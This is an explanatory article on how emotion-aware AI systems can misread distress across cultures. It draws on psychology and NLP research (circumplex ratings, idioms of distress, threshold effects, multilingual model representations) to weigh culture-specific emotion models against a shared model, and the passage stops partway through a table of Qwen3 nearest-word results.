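# Emotion-aware AI across cultures: how distress is misread and whether culture-specific emotion models would help

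## How emotion-aware systems turn expressions into decisions

An emotion-aware system is software that infers a person's emotional state from text, voice, face or behaviour and acts on that inference. Chatbots, mental-health services and content moderation teams can all use it. The software can misread people who differ from those whose words and judgements were used to build it. The same word or expression can be more or less pleasant, or more or less intense, in one population than in another, so the software may miss distress or overestimate it. Developers could build a separate emotion model for each culture, improve a single shared model, or have the software infer less and ask the person more. The choice depends on the details of the few steps between a person's words and a decision.

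### From a message to an action

Suppose someone types to a chatbot, "I think too much at night and I don't sleep." The software turns the message into an emotion label, such as "sad" or "anxious", or into a number, say 5.4 on a distress scale from 0 to 10. The developers have set a threshold at 6, so the chatbot offers some advice about sleep in its ordinary tone. If the score were 6.3, it might soften its tone and give a crisis line's phone number. A clinic could use the same score for triage, setting the person's place in a queue by how urgently they seem to need help. On a social media platform, the score might determine whether a moderator reviews the post.

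OpenAI's ChatGPT uses a pipeline of this kind. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026, an optional feature that lets users name an adult whom ChatGPT may alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes the steps. Automated monitoring looks for talk of self-harm that indicates a serious safety concern. If it detects any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief notification by email, text message or in the app.

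In this process, reviewers see only the conversations that the automated stage flags, so they can dismiss false alarms but can't catch the cases it misses. NPR estimates, from data OpenAI released, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT.

### Valence, arousal and the circumplex

The two common ways to record an emotional state are to label it and to place it on scales. Two scales are used almost everywhere. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. The two can vary separately. For example, a party and a flower are both pleasant, but only the party is active.

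The standard map of the two comes from the psychologist James Russell. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, gave 36 Canadian undergraduates 28 words for feelings and had them sort each word into one of eight categories, among them pleasure, arousal, misery and sleepiness. From the sorting he calculated an angle for every word, with pleasure at 0°, arousal at 90°, displeasure at 180° and sleepiness at 270°. The words spread out around a circle, and this circular map is the circumplex. The cosine of a word's angle gives its valence and the sine gives its arousal, each between −1 and 1. Six everyday emotions land as follows:

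| Word | Angle | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 7.8° | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Excited | 48.6° | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Tense | 92.8° | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| Sad | 207.5° | −0.89 | −0.46 |
| Tired | 267.7° | −0.04 | −1.00 |
| Calm | 316.2° | 0.72 | −0.69 |

Software that flagged only low valence would detect "sad" but barely register "tense", which sits at the top of the circle with a valence close to zero. Russell put distress at 135°, as unpleasant and agitated, and depression at 225°, as unpleasant and slowed down. Clinicians and developers mostly use "distress" more loosely, for either kind of suffering, so a distress detector has to cover both regions of the circle.

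Russell's map held up when he scaled the same words in two other ways, with each solution accounting for 94 or 95 per cent of the variance in the others. But when 343 students rated how they had felt that day, "sad", "gloomy" and "depressed" moved towards plain displeasure. Even on one campus, the position of "sad" depended somewhat on whether people were sorting words or describing their own day. Psychologists also dispute whether two dimensions are enough. In *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) describe valence and arousal as perhaps the most agreed-upon dimensions, but they also report that two research groups used the same videos and one found 27 dimensions while the other found 3, largely because they analysed their data differently.

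To use the map, a system needs coordinates for ordinary language. One source is a lexicon, a list of words with scores. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) describes one with about 55,000 English words and phrases. About eight people on average rated each of the newest entries from −3 to 3, and the lexicon gives the average ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. When Mohammad randomly split the raters into two halves, the valence scores from each half correlated at 0.99, which is very high agreement. But about 95 per cent of the raters lived in the United States, and the instructions asked for the answer that most English speakers would give, so the correlation does not establish whether English speakers in Lagos or Mumbai would have scored the words the same way.

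### What the label is supposed to capture

If the software labels the late-evening message "sad", the label could be a claim about what the writer feels, what the writer has expressed, or what an observer perceives in the text. A clinic cares about a fourth thing, clinical risk, which is whether this person is likely to come to harm or has a condition that needs treatment. A system can be right about any one of these and wrong about the rest.

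Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, measured how much the first three differ. They collected 7,200 social media posts with text and images from the people who had written them. Each writer named the emotion an event had caused and the emotion their post about it expressed. In about 10 per cent of posts, the main emotion expressed differed from the main emotion felt. Writers tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added new ones, perhaps because they preferred to show more socially acceptable emotions.

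Three readers then judged each of 1,440 posts. The researchers scored the judgements with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding true cases and avoiding false ones. Readers matched authors at 0.47 and each other at 0.57, so they often shared an interpretation that was not the author's. Taking the majority vote of the readers raised the match with authors only to 0.48. Readers did much better when they understood what had happened to the author. F1 was 0.61 in the quarter of judgements where the reader's account of the event was closest to the author's, and 0.34 in the quarter where it was furthest. Everyone in the study was a native English speaker in the UK or Ireland, so these gaps appear even between people who share a first language and live in the same or neighbouring countries.

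This matters because readers supply most of the labels on which developers train and test emotion software. In SemEval, a series of contests in which research teams work on the same language data, one 2025 task was to predict perceived emotion, the one that most readers would infer (Morozov, Mogilevskii and Shirnin, 2025, *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11*). That is a legitimate target, but a high score shows only that software predicts readers' judgments. If readers misjudge writers from another population, software that repeats their mistake is still scored as correct. Some researchers collect separate labels for expressed, perceived and felt emotion, as in the dataset in *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication* (2025), which comes from 73 people in simulated dialogues.

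Culture can widen the gap between feeling and expression. Noba's psychology teaching text *Culture and Emotion* describes an experiment in which European Americans and Hmong Americans relived happy, proud and loving moments. Both groups reported feelings of similar strength, and their heart rates and other bodily responses did not differ. But the European Americans smiled more often and more intensely. A camera-based system that measured happiness by smiles would have wrongly scored the Hmong Americans as less happy.

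The link between expression and clinical risk can also differ between cultural groups. When researchers showed people sad or amusing film clips, depressed European Americans responded less intensely than European Americans without depression. Noba reports that depressed East Asian Americans showed no such reduction, and in some cases responded more strongly than East Asian Americans without depression. A flat response is therefore some evidence of depression in European Americans but little or none in East Asian Americans, even if the software measures the response perfectly.

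### Idioms of distress

People can also convey suffering without naming an emotion. The late-evening message used no word like "sad" or "hopeless" and mentioned only thinking and sleeplessness. But in many places, "thinking too much" is an idiom of distress, a locally shared way of expressing suffering. *“Thinking a Lot” Among the Khwe of South Africa* notes that the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, includes *kufungisisa*, which means "thinking too much" in the Shona language of Zimbabwe.

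In *Thinking too much*, Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues (2015) reviewed 138 publications on such phrases, most of them from Africa and Southeast Asia. Speakers connected the phrase with sleeplessness, headaches, sadness, poverty and a husband's infidelity, and in 14 of the studies people believed that thinking too much could lead to death, including by suicide. Other people used the phrase for problems they considered ordinary rather than an illness. It overlaps with depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress to varying degrees, and Kaiser and colleagues warn against treating it as a local name for any of them. Adding it to a list of alarm words would therefore be a poor solution, because it only sometimes signals danger and its use varies widely within cultures as well as between them.

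Leaving it out can also cause software to miss distress. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* found repetitive thinking reported in five of the symptom analyses it covered, yet the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, does not list repetitive negative thinking as a symptom of depression. Software that scored text strictly against that list would ignore the first half of the message. Questionnaires have the same weakness. *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions* (Cork, Kaiser and White, 2019) cites earlier research in which standard scales missed distress that came out in interviews.

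### Culture and its proxies

Culture here means the ideas and practices that people in a group share and pass on, including their expectations about which feelings to show and to whom. Databases don't record this directly, so researchers use a proxy, usually language or country, and sometimes ethnicity. The survey *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) reviewed 90 studies of language models and found that 37 used region as the proxy, 35 used language and 17 used both. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers and concluded that the makers of cultural datasets still rely more on coarse proxies than on established frameworks from social science.

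In practice, a "culture-specific" model is specific to whatever proxies for culture its builders managed to record, such as country, language or ethnicity. These proxies are useful but imperfect. Hmong Americans and European Americans live in the same country, and many in both groups speak English, so neither country nor language would have separated the people who smiled less from the people who smiled more. Ethnicity would have done so in that experiment, but it groups recent immigrants with people whose grandparents were born in Minnesota. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) makes a similar point about studies that change the language of a model's instructions, or tell the model to adopt a persona, and observe that its answers shift. These methods give only a partial view of a culture.

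### One threshold, two groups

A small difference in scores can make a system miss many more people at risk if it raises an alarm only above a threshold. As an invented example, suppose that people at risk in group A score 7 on average on a system's distress scale, that their scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and that the alarm goes off at 6. The threshold is one standard deviation below the average, and about 84 per cent of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the system detects about 84 per cent of the people at risk in this group. This share of true cases detected is called recall.

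People at risk in group B are just as distressed, but their wording scores one point lower. Their average is 6, exactly at the threshold, and recall drops to 50 per cent. Of 1,000 people at risk in each group, the alarm misses about 159 in group A and 500 in group B. Testing everyone together could easily hide this gap, because if B made up a tenth of the people at risk, overall recall would still be about 81 per cent.

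The reverse error occurs among people who are not at risk. Suppose their scores average 4 in group A and 3 in group B, with the same spread. Suppose also that people in a third group, C, speak more dramatically in everyday life, so every member scores one point higher than a comparable person in group A.

| Group | Missed, per 1,000 people at risk | False alarms, per 1,000 people not at risk |
|---|---|---|
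| A | 159 | 23 |
| B | 500 | 1 |
| C | 23 | 159 |

Group C gets nearly seven times as many false alarms as group A. Because most people are not at risk, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. If one person in a hundred is at risk, roughly one alarm in four is genuine in group A, almost four in five in group B, and one in seventeen in group C. Reviewers who saw only the alarms would probably think the system worked best for group B, where it misses half of the people at risk.

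Lowering the threshold to 5 for group B would bring its recall back to 84 per cent, with no more false alarms than group A has. But whoever sets the threshold would need to know who belongs to group B and that its lower scores come from wording rather than milder distress. They cannot determine the cause from the scores alone, because a less distressed group would produce the same scores.

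## The case for culture-specific emotion models

Some researchers think that gaps like the one between groups A and B often begin with the words themselves, because two populations can use the same emotion word for somewhat different feelings. They want a separate emotion model for each population, or at least one that developers have adapted or calibrated for it. Their argument has four steps:

1. People learn what emotion words mean from the community around them.
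2. A label such as "depressed" therefore carries the valence and arousal that this community gives it.
3. A model built from one community's language applies those values to everyone.
4. When someone from another community writes "depressed", the model misjudges how bad they feel and the software responds wrongly.

Bann and Bryson (2013) made an early version of this case in *Measuring Cultural Relativity of Emotional Valence and Arousal using Semantic Clustering*. They start from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory that emotion words are concepts, which people begin learning in infancy and revise throughout life. A child feels something in a particular situation, attaches a word to it, and learns which combinations of feeling and situation the word covers. If experiences differ systematically between communities, the concepts should differ too. A very different concept of "depressed",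 Bann and Bryson wrote, "would require a different understanding and response".

### Twelve words on Twitter

Bann and Bryson looked for such differences in 5,625,844 English-language tweets they collected between October 2012 and January 2013. Each contained one of twelve emotion words: angry, ashamed, calm, depressed, excited, happy, interested, sad, scared, sleepy, stressed or surprised. They used each account's time zone as a proxy for culture. Their Asian region included Tokyo, Beijing and Jakarta, their European region ran from Dublin to Athens, and their North American region covered four time zones in the United States and Canada. About half of the tweets came from none of the three regions.

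They then took 1,000 tweets per word from each region, plus six control samples of the same size drawn from the whole collection regardless of time zone. The analysis therefore used at most 108,000 tweets, about 2 per cent of the collection.

Bann and Bryson calculated each emotion word's valence and arousal from tweets, without asking people to rate the words. They used latent semantic analysis, which treats two texts as similar if their words tend to occur in similar contexts. For each tweet, their program deleted the emotion word, found the most similar other tweet in the same sample, and recorded which emotion word that closest match had contained. They had already sorted the twelve words into positive and negative, and into engaged and disengaged, following published circumplex models. A word's valence was the percentage of its tweets whose closest match had contained a positive word,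 and its arousal was the percentage whose closest match had contained an engaged word. For example, if 300 of the 1,000 "depressed" tweets in a sample were matched to tweets that had contained positive words like "happy" and "calm", the valence of "depressed" in that sample would be 30 per cent. Finally, they subtracted the average across all nine samples to show how each region differed from that average.

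The use of "sad" and "stressed" varied least between samples. When Bann and Bryson added up each word's distances from its central position, "sad" scored 17.9 and "stressed" 19.7, compared with 29.6 for "depressed" and 32.9 for "surprised". The Asian sample used "depressed" much more negatively than the other regions or any of the controls. If these findings are right, a detector could safely score "sad" the same way everywhere, but a score for "depressed" learned from North Americans would understate how negatively many Asian users meant it.

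The evidence for this is weak, though. All of the tweets were in English, and Bann and Bryson acknowledge that people in Asia who tweet in English may be unusual. Some were presumably writing in a second language, and they may have used "depressed" more literally than native speakers, who might use it about a football result. The method also fixes in advance whether each word is positive or negative. "Sleepy" counts as positive in all three regions, although Russell's map put "tired" at almost exactly neutral. So the study measures how a word's meaning shifts by comparing it with eleven other words whose meanings it assumes are stable.

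The six controls should all have landed near the centre of the map, but two did not, possibly because North American tweets dominated the collection. "Ashamed" had the largest total, 40.7, but Bann and Bryson set it aside because one control sample had produced a strange result. The totals for the other words also include the controls. The total for "sad" averages about 2 percentage points across the nine samples, roughly what chance alone would produce with 1,000 tweets per word. "Depressed" averages 3.3 points, more than chance would suggest, but the total doesn't show how much of that came from the regions and how much from the controls. Bann and Bryson call the regional differences significant without reporting a significance test.

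Even the main finding on arousal is uncertain. In the abstract, Asians are more positive but less aroused, but in the results section, the differences in arousal between Asia and North America are negligible. The study is best read as an early reason to suspect that "depressed" varies more than "sad". Later researchers measured this more directly by collecting ratings from native speakers.

### Which feelings people learn to value

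Psychologists have better evidence that communities teach people how to regard their feelings. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford, studies ideal affect, her term for the states people want to feel. In the Noba text, she reports that North Americans tend to prefer excitement and enthusiasm, while people in China, Japan and Korea generally prefer calm and peacefulness. All these states are pleasant, but they differ in arousal.

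One experiment suggests that children can pick up such preferences from stories. Bestselling children's storybooks in the United States have more exciting content than those in Taiwan, so researchers randomly assigned European American, Asian American and Taiwanese preschoolers to hear either exciting or calm stories. Children who had heard exciting stories then wanted the loud, fast drum, while those who had heard calm stories wanted the quiet, slow one. The effect appeared in all three groups, which suggests that exposure matters more than ancestry, at least over one sitting.

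Ideal affect also bears on depression. Depression was higher among European Americans who felt less excitement and other high-arousal pleasant states, and among Hong Kong Chinese who felt less calm. A wellbeing app designed to detect a loss of enthusiasm might therefore work better for European Americans than for Hong Kong Chinese. It might also mistake contentment for a problem, since Tsai notes that North Americans often misread Asian Americans' calm as boredom or disengagement.

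However, none of this shows that the word "calm" has different coordinates in Chicago and Hong Kong. People in both cities could agree exactly on how pleasant and how quiet calm is, but differ in how much they miss it. Developers could then use one shared map of emotion words, but they would need separate norms for judging what a person's position on the map implies about their health.

### "Frustration" and "pride"

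Other words do seem to differ in meaning between languages. The English word "frustration" has close relatives in Spanish, French and German, and dictionaries list them as translations of each other. But Soriano and Ogarkova (2025), in *The meaning of ‘frustration’ across languages*, found that the English word is much closer in meaning to anger than the others are.

In one of their four studies, 254 native speakers rated anger words in their own language on 95 features, such as whether someone feeling the emotion would speak loudly or feel weak. Soriano and Ogarkova then correlated the profile of each "frustration" word with those of typical anger words:

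| Language | Correlation of "frustration" with typical anger words |
|---|---|
| English | *annoyed* 0.83, *angry* 0.75 |
| French | *colère* 0.59 |
| Spanish | *rabia* 0.42, *ira* 0.27 |
| German | *Zorn* 0.41, *Wut* 0.14, *Ärger* 0.13 |

English speakers associated frustration with talking loudly and lifting the chin, while speakers of the other three languages associated it with feeling weak, slumping and being alone. The results of the other studies were mostly consistent with this difference. When people named what they would feel in scenarios such as losing work to a computer crash just before a deadline, English speakers mentioned frustration about as often as anger, while the others mentioned it far less often than their main anger word. In large collections of text, the closest synonym of English "frustration" was "anger", but the top five synonyms of the equivalent word in each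 of the other languages included no anger words.

Soriano and Ogarkova propose that all four words refer to a blocked goal, but the English one has come to imply that the person can do something about it. People who think they can act tend to get angry, and people who think they can't tend to feel sad or afraid. A chatbot that reads the Spanish *estoy frustrado* as English "I'm frustrated" might try to calm a customer down as if they were angry, when they are closer to giving up.

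Some of the samples were small, with only 11 English speakers in the scenario study and 36 in the ratings. Soriano and Ogarkova also stress that they measured default meanings, and that the four words may mean exactly the same thing in a particular sentence. The problem would also be hard to fix with local valence and arousal scores, because the difference they describe is mainly one of power, or how able a person feels to act, and the circumplex has no axis for that. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly aroused, so two-dimensional scores can easily confuse them in any language. A Spanish lexicon would help more with *desesperación*, which earlier research cited by Soriano and Ogarkova found to be a high-arousal emotion, whereas English "despair" is a low-arousal one.

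Pride is a less convincing example, although advocates often use it. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) cites a 2013 chapter for the claim that Western speakers generally see pride more positively than Asian speakers do. But the abstract of that chapter, *The meaning of pride across cultures* (van Osch, Breugelmans and colleagues), calls the cultural variation "limited" and says most of it is in how people express pride rather than how they experience it.

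*Exploring the cultural conceptualization of emotions across national language varieties* (Soares da Silva, 2020) compared 23 countries and found strong similarities. Where the countries differed, pride was more negative in those where people more readily accept inequalities of power. Contrary to the usual stereotype, Eastern samples associated pride with showing off more than Western samples did.

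Expression also depends on the situation. In *On the context dependence of emotion displays*, van Osch, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans used archival data from Olympic and national championships and found that observers saw less pride in Chinese gold medallists than in American ones when the winners had beaten competitors from their own group. A model calibrated for China would still need information about whom the athlete had defeated.

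### How English meanings get into a model

Differences between speakers matter here only if software fails to learn them. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) argued that multilingual models do fail, because training pushes other languages towards English. They studied XLM-RoBERTa, a widely used model that represents each phrase as a list of numbers called an embedding. Phrases with similar meanings should have similar embeddings.

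Havaldar and colleagues took phrases like "I feel joy" for 271 emotions, measured how far each lay from the other emotions in a language model, and correlated the distances in English with those in another language. With a separate model for each language, the correlation with English was 0.22 for Spanish, 0.21 for Chinese and 0.06 for Japanese. With a single multilingual model, the correlations were 0.63, 0.44 and 0.49. They concluded that the multilingual model had anchored the other languages' emotions to English ones.

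That may be partly right, but different teams built the separate models from different text, so some of the disagreement between them probably isn't cultural. The non-English phrases were also machine translations of an English list, and the 271 English emotions produced only 210 distinct Chinese translations.

Havaldar and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how they would feel in 19 situations, such as guests keeping their shoes on indoors. Eight volunteers, two for each language, rated the answers. Chinese and Japanese prompts produced less culturally appropriate answers than English prompts that added "You live in China" or the equivalent for Japan. The researchers compared GPT-4 in Japanese to "an American fluent in Japanese but unaware of Japanese culture or values".

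Ries and colleagues examined three newer open models, Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3, in versions with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared the models' internal representations of emotion words in personal stories to find which words were closest to "frustrated". In English, "angry" was among the five nearest in all three models. In Spanish, the nearest words included *desanimado* (discouraged) and *angustiado* (distressed), much as Soriano and Ogarkova would predict. The French results were more mixed, with *furieux* (furious) on every list. So a single multilingual model can learn at least some of these differences.

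English still had an advantage. Ries and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to recover the valence of French and Spanish words from the models' internal representations. The probes were better at recovering the valence of a word's English translation than the valence native speakers had given the original word. This somewhat supports the claim that models import English values, but it concerns what researchers can extract from a model, and a chatbot's replies may not reflect it.

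### When distress takes another form

The case for local models is easier to make where people describe distress without using an emotion word. *Explanatory models of depression in sub-Saharan Africa* describes *nger yec*, a condition recognised in South Sudan. It includes all the core DSM symptoms of depression except excessive guilt, but local people identify it by stomach pain and diarrhoea. One participant explained that when a father dies all of his sons will cry, but the son with *nger yec* cries too much and feels it in his stomach. If that son wrote about his stomach, software trained to recognise depression from American posts might classify his message as a digestive complaint.

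Translation can also reverse the order of urgency. *Okweraliikirira and Okwenyamira* reports that people living with HIV in Rakai, Uganda, distinguished *okweraliikirira* (worry or apprehension) from *okwenyamira* (being in deep or many thoughts) and generally considered *okwenyamira* more severe. In English, "deep in thought" sounds more harmless than "worried", so a triage tool that relied on translation could easily rank *okweraliikirira* as more urgent.

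People may describe distress in both local and familiar terms. *Illness explanatory models of depression among young people in low-resource settings* reports that young people in Ghana and Zimbabwe mentioned thinking too much, headaches and body pains when describing depression, but also sadness and loss of interest. A model that recognised only sadness and loss of interest would still identify some of the people a culture-specific model would. How many it would miss depends on how often the other signs occur without these two, which a list of symptoms doesn't show.

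Psychiatrists at two hospitals in Wenzhou, China, have made a similar argument about suicide prevention. In *The imperative for culturally specific suicide prevention models beyond the Western gaze*, Ruan, Qian and Lin (2026) point out that 77 per cent of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries, while most of the theories and tools for preventing them come from wealthy Western countries. Those tools rely heavily on people saying that they are suicidal. Ruan and colleagues argue that in much of East Asia, saying so to an outsider can make the whole family lose face, and that many people there regard silent endurance as a sign of maturity. Patients may instead report headaches, chest tightness or fatigue. Ruan and colleagues believe that these patients are describing their suffering as they feel it, and are not just avoiding stigma.

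Ruan and colleagues also discuss patients who believe their family would be better off without them. A therapist using standard cognitive behavioural therapy would usually treat this belief as a distorted thought and challenge it. Ruan and colleagues think that in a culture where people define themselves by their duties to their family, the belief may be a moral judgement about a real failure, and contradicting it could drive the patient away. They suggest presenting recovery as a way to fulfil those duties.

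They still accept that feeling like a burden is a risk factor for suicide, so a detector would be right to flag the sentence in both Boston and Wenzhou. Only the chatbot's reply would need to differ. The case for changing detection itself rests on the people who never say the sentence.

The article is a perspective piece with no new data. Ruan and colleagues call for long-term studies to test whether loss of face predicts suicide attempts in East Asia better than the usual Western risk factors, so their main claim about risk is still a hypothesis. They also acknowledge that adapted versions of Western therapies have reduced suicide attempts in some Asian groups.

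### What advocates ask for

Advocates agree more on the problem than on the remedy. Many want better data. Havaldar and colleagues suggest training multilingual models on text that is better balanced across languages and cultures. In *The humanitarian AI paradox*, van der Boor and van der Boor (2026) worry that systems trained mainly on Western clinical categories will misread distress in crisis zones and make the wrong referral or none. They want aid agencies and donors to help pay for training datasets in underrepresented languages. Better data could be used to train a single shared model, so someone could support collecting it without wanting separate models.

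Others want separate norms. Bann and Bryson propose a circumplex for each culture, which in practice would mean a different table of valence and arousal scores for the same words. Clinical researchers similarly adapt questionnaires. *Cognitive interviewing to assess and adapt three measures of mental health symptoms* describes how researchers in Rakai examined a standard depression questionnaire and a three-item one that asks whether, how much and how often people have been "thinking a lot". Ruan and colleagues want suicide risk assessments outside the West to keep Western methods, including the standard questions about mood and suicidal thoughts, but also ask about shame, family conflict and bodily distress.

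Separate thresholds would be the smallest change to the software. They follow naturally from Bann and Bryson's argument, but Bann and Bryson don't propose any and couldn't have derived them from their data. Setting a threshold for distress requires data from people whose actual condition has been assessed, and the tweets they used didn't include such assessments.

Fully separate models are the most demanding option. Havaldar and colleagues mention stronger models for individual non-English languages as one possible direction, alongside balanced multilingual training. Van der Boor and van der Boor note that aid organisations could further train an open model on regional protocols, but they know of no evaluation of such a model in humanitarian mental health care.

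Developers of separate models would also have to decide how finely to divide people. Soares da Silva analysed 488 uses in blogs of two Portuguese words for pride and vanity, and found that writers in Portugal more often expressed pride in other people, while Brazilians more often expressed pride in themselves. He also cites research in which southern Italians associated *orgoglio* (pride) with more negative feelings than northern Italians did. One model per language would miss both differences. Bann and Bryson used even coarser regions, giving Tokyo and Jakarta a single set of scores.

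## The case for one shared model

A shared model is one emotion model that developers use for every population, though it can still treat populations differently. A lexicon stores one score per word, but a large language model infers a word's meaning from the surrounding text, so a single model could place English "frustrated" near anger and Spanish *frustrado* near discouragement. The case for sharing is that emotion words are organised similarly everywhere, that large models may already learn local differences from their training text, and that splitting the data would leave small populations with weak models.

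### What 2,474 languages have in common

The broadest evidence of common structure comes from colexification, where one word covers two concepts. Persian uses *ænduh* for both grief and regret, while the Sirkhi dialect of Dargwa uses *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Concepts that share a word tend to be ones that speakers find similar, so Persian speakers may think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers may think of it as closer to anxiety.

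Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, gathered colexifications (cases where one word names two concepts) from 2,474 languages. They built a network of the same 24 emotion concepts for each of 20 language families, with a stronger link between two concepts if more languages in the family used one word for both. An algorithm then grouped closely linked concepts into clusters. The researchers compared the families' clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two sets of clusters are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

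The average index was 0.09, compared with 0.35 for colour concepts, which the researchers analysed in the same way. Anxiety was closely related to fear in Tai-Kadai languages, but closer to grief and regret in Austroasiatic languages. Neighbouring language families agreed somewhat more than distant ones, which is consistent with people passing on and borrowing ideas about emotion. So far, these results seem to support separate models.

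Jackson and colleagues found the common structure when they tested what kept the clusters apart. They had 200 online participants rate the concepts on six dimensions, then measured how much worse a statistical model predicted the clusters without each dimension. Removing valence worsened the fit by 323.5 points on average, and removing activation, their term for arousal, worsened it by 208.8. Removing any other dimension worsened it by no more than 36. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families they could analyse, and activation was the best in the other six. Pleasant and unpleasant concepts rarely shared a cluster, although some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love.

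This is a good reason to build every population's model around the same two axes, but it doesn't show where a word belongs on them. The analysis used one set of ratings from 200 participants for every language, so it could not have shown that anxiety is more unpleasant in one language family than in another. It could also miss differences that matter for particular words. Dominance, which is close to the sense of power that separates English "frustration" from its Spanish relative, made a difference of only 26 points. The two axes may not be what people share most, since *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* found that English and Japanese speakers agreed more on specific emotions than on valence or arousal.

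Some companies make a similar argument about faces and voices. Writing for Hume AI, Brooks (2024) argues in *Are emotional expressions universal?* that expressions have largely shared meanings worldwide. Hume sells software that measures emotional expression, so it has a commercial interest in this being true, because one product could then serve every market. Still, Brooks cites substantial evidence. In videos from 144 countries, 16 facial expressions occurred in particular situations, such as weddings and funerals, and about 70 per cent of these links were the same across 12 world regions. In Hume's own study of more than 15,000 people in five countries, the emotions people heard in laughs, sighs and similar sounds were 79 per cent the same. But a system that acts on distress could go wrong in the remaining 20 or 30 per cent, and Brooks accepts that one facial expression can convey different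 emotions in different cultures.

### From pride and shame to shared features

A common map of emotion is of little use if a model places everyone's words where English speakers would. In 2023 there was reason to think that models did this. Havaldar and colleagues tested them on pride and shame because psychologists had reported that people in Japan hold back pride more than Americans do and accept shame more readily. They placed "I am proud" and "I am ashamed", in English and Japanese, on axes for valence (pleasantness) and arousal built from XLM-RoBERTa's embeddings. As they had predicted, English pride was slightly more pleasant than Japanese pride, and English shame slightly more unpleasant than Japanese shame. They had also predicted that English pride would score higher on arousal, but it did not, and they judged the result inconclusive.

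They then gave GPT-3 six scenarios, such as receiving an award in front of coworkers, and calculated how likely it was to continue with "I feel proud" or "I feel embarrassed". If the model had learned the reported norms, pride should have been more likely in English and embarrassment more likely in Japanese, but the results showed no consistent pattern.

These results are mostly out of date because developers have replaced the models. Pride was also a hard test, since the real difference between cultures may be small.

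Two years later, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. Two of them list the AI company 01.AI as an affiliation. The team studied Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features that are easier to interpret. For each of 26 emotions, they recorded which features were activated by up to ten closely related words in English and in Chinese. One version of the Gemma analysis gave 8,249 features for English and 7,947 for Chinese, with 5,662 in common.

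That overlap is less impressive than it sounds. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, and about half counted as emotional in each language. Two random selections of that size would share about 4,000 features.

In a better test, Wu and colleagues used the shared features to predict people's valence and arousal ratings for 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. The shared features predicted the ratings about as well as the full set did, and much better than features from outside both emotion sets. A predictor trained on English ratings also worked on Chinese words, and vice versa, but less accurately than one trained on the same language. The models therefore had a common core of emotional meaning, but some of that meaning was specific to each language.

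Wu and colleagues also added an emotion's features to a model's internal activity, which made its sentences about neutral topics express that emotion more strongly. This is causal evidence about the tone of the model's own writing, not about how well it detects someone else's distress. The steering was also imprecise. In one Chinese example, they steered a Nobel prizewinner's speech towards confusion, but the model wrote about loneliness and pain.

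Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, intervened in a task closer to what an emotion-aware system does, which was labelling the emotions in a sentence. They showed a model a few solved examples in one language and averaged the activity of the components that carry information about the task. They then added this average, called a function vector, while the model labelled new sentences without examples. These are F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the open model Qwen3-8B:

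| Language of the sentences | No vector | Vector from English | Vector from the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| German | 16.9 | 44.1 | 41.9 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 72.1 | 74.5 |

English examples helped with German and Chinese slightly more than examples in those languages did. Xue and colleagues conclude that the vectors carry task information that depends little on the language. That is probably right, but the information might largely be an instruction like "answer with emotion words from this list", which would transfer well even if the model misinterpreted some of the local emotion words.

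*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) reports a "universal emotional subspace", which calls for similar caution. The study compared eight datasets, including German plays and Hindi short stories, and found that each emotion pointed in nearly the same direction inside a model whichever dataset it came from. Average similarities were between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. But simple classifiers trained on this shared space had an average accuracy of only 39 to 47 per cent. A model can therefore represent emotions in much the same way across languages while classifiers that use those representations still mislabel many individual texts.

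### Two hundred feelings in four languages

Ries and colleagues looked for local differences more directly. For English, Spanish, French and Mandarin, they took the 200 words people most often used to complete "I feel ..." in online posts, and up to 20 passages for each word. They recorded a model's internal activity at the word in each passage and averaged it to get one list of numbers per word. They then used the cosine similarity between every pair of lists, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, to build networks like those of Jackson and colleagues.

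The words closest to "frustrated" in Qwen3 show what a difference in meaning looks like inside a model:

| Language | Five nearest words, with cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| English | *annoyed* 0.74, *irritated* 0.72, *upset* 0.63, *angry* 0.63, *furious* 0.62 |
| French | *vexé* (offended) 0.54, *énervé* (irritated) 0.51, *déçue* (disappointed) 0.49, *désemparé* (helpless) 0.49, *furieux* (furious) 0.49 |
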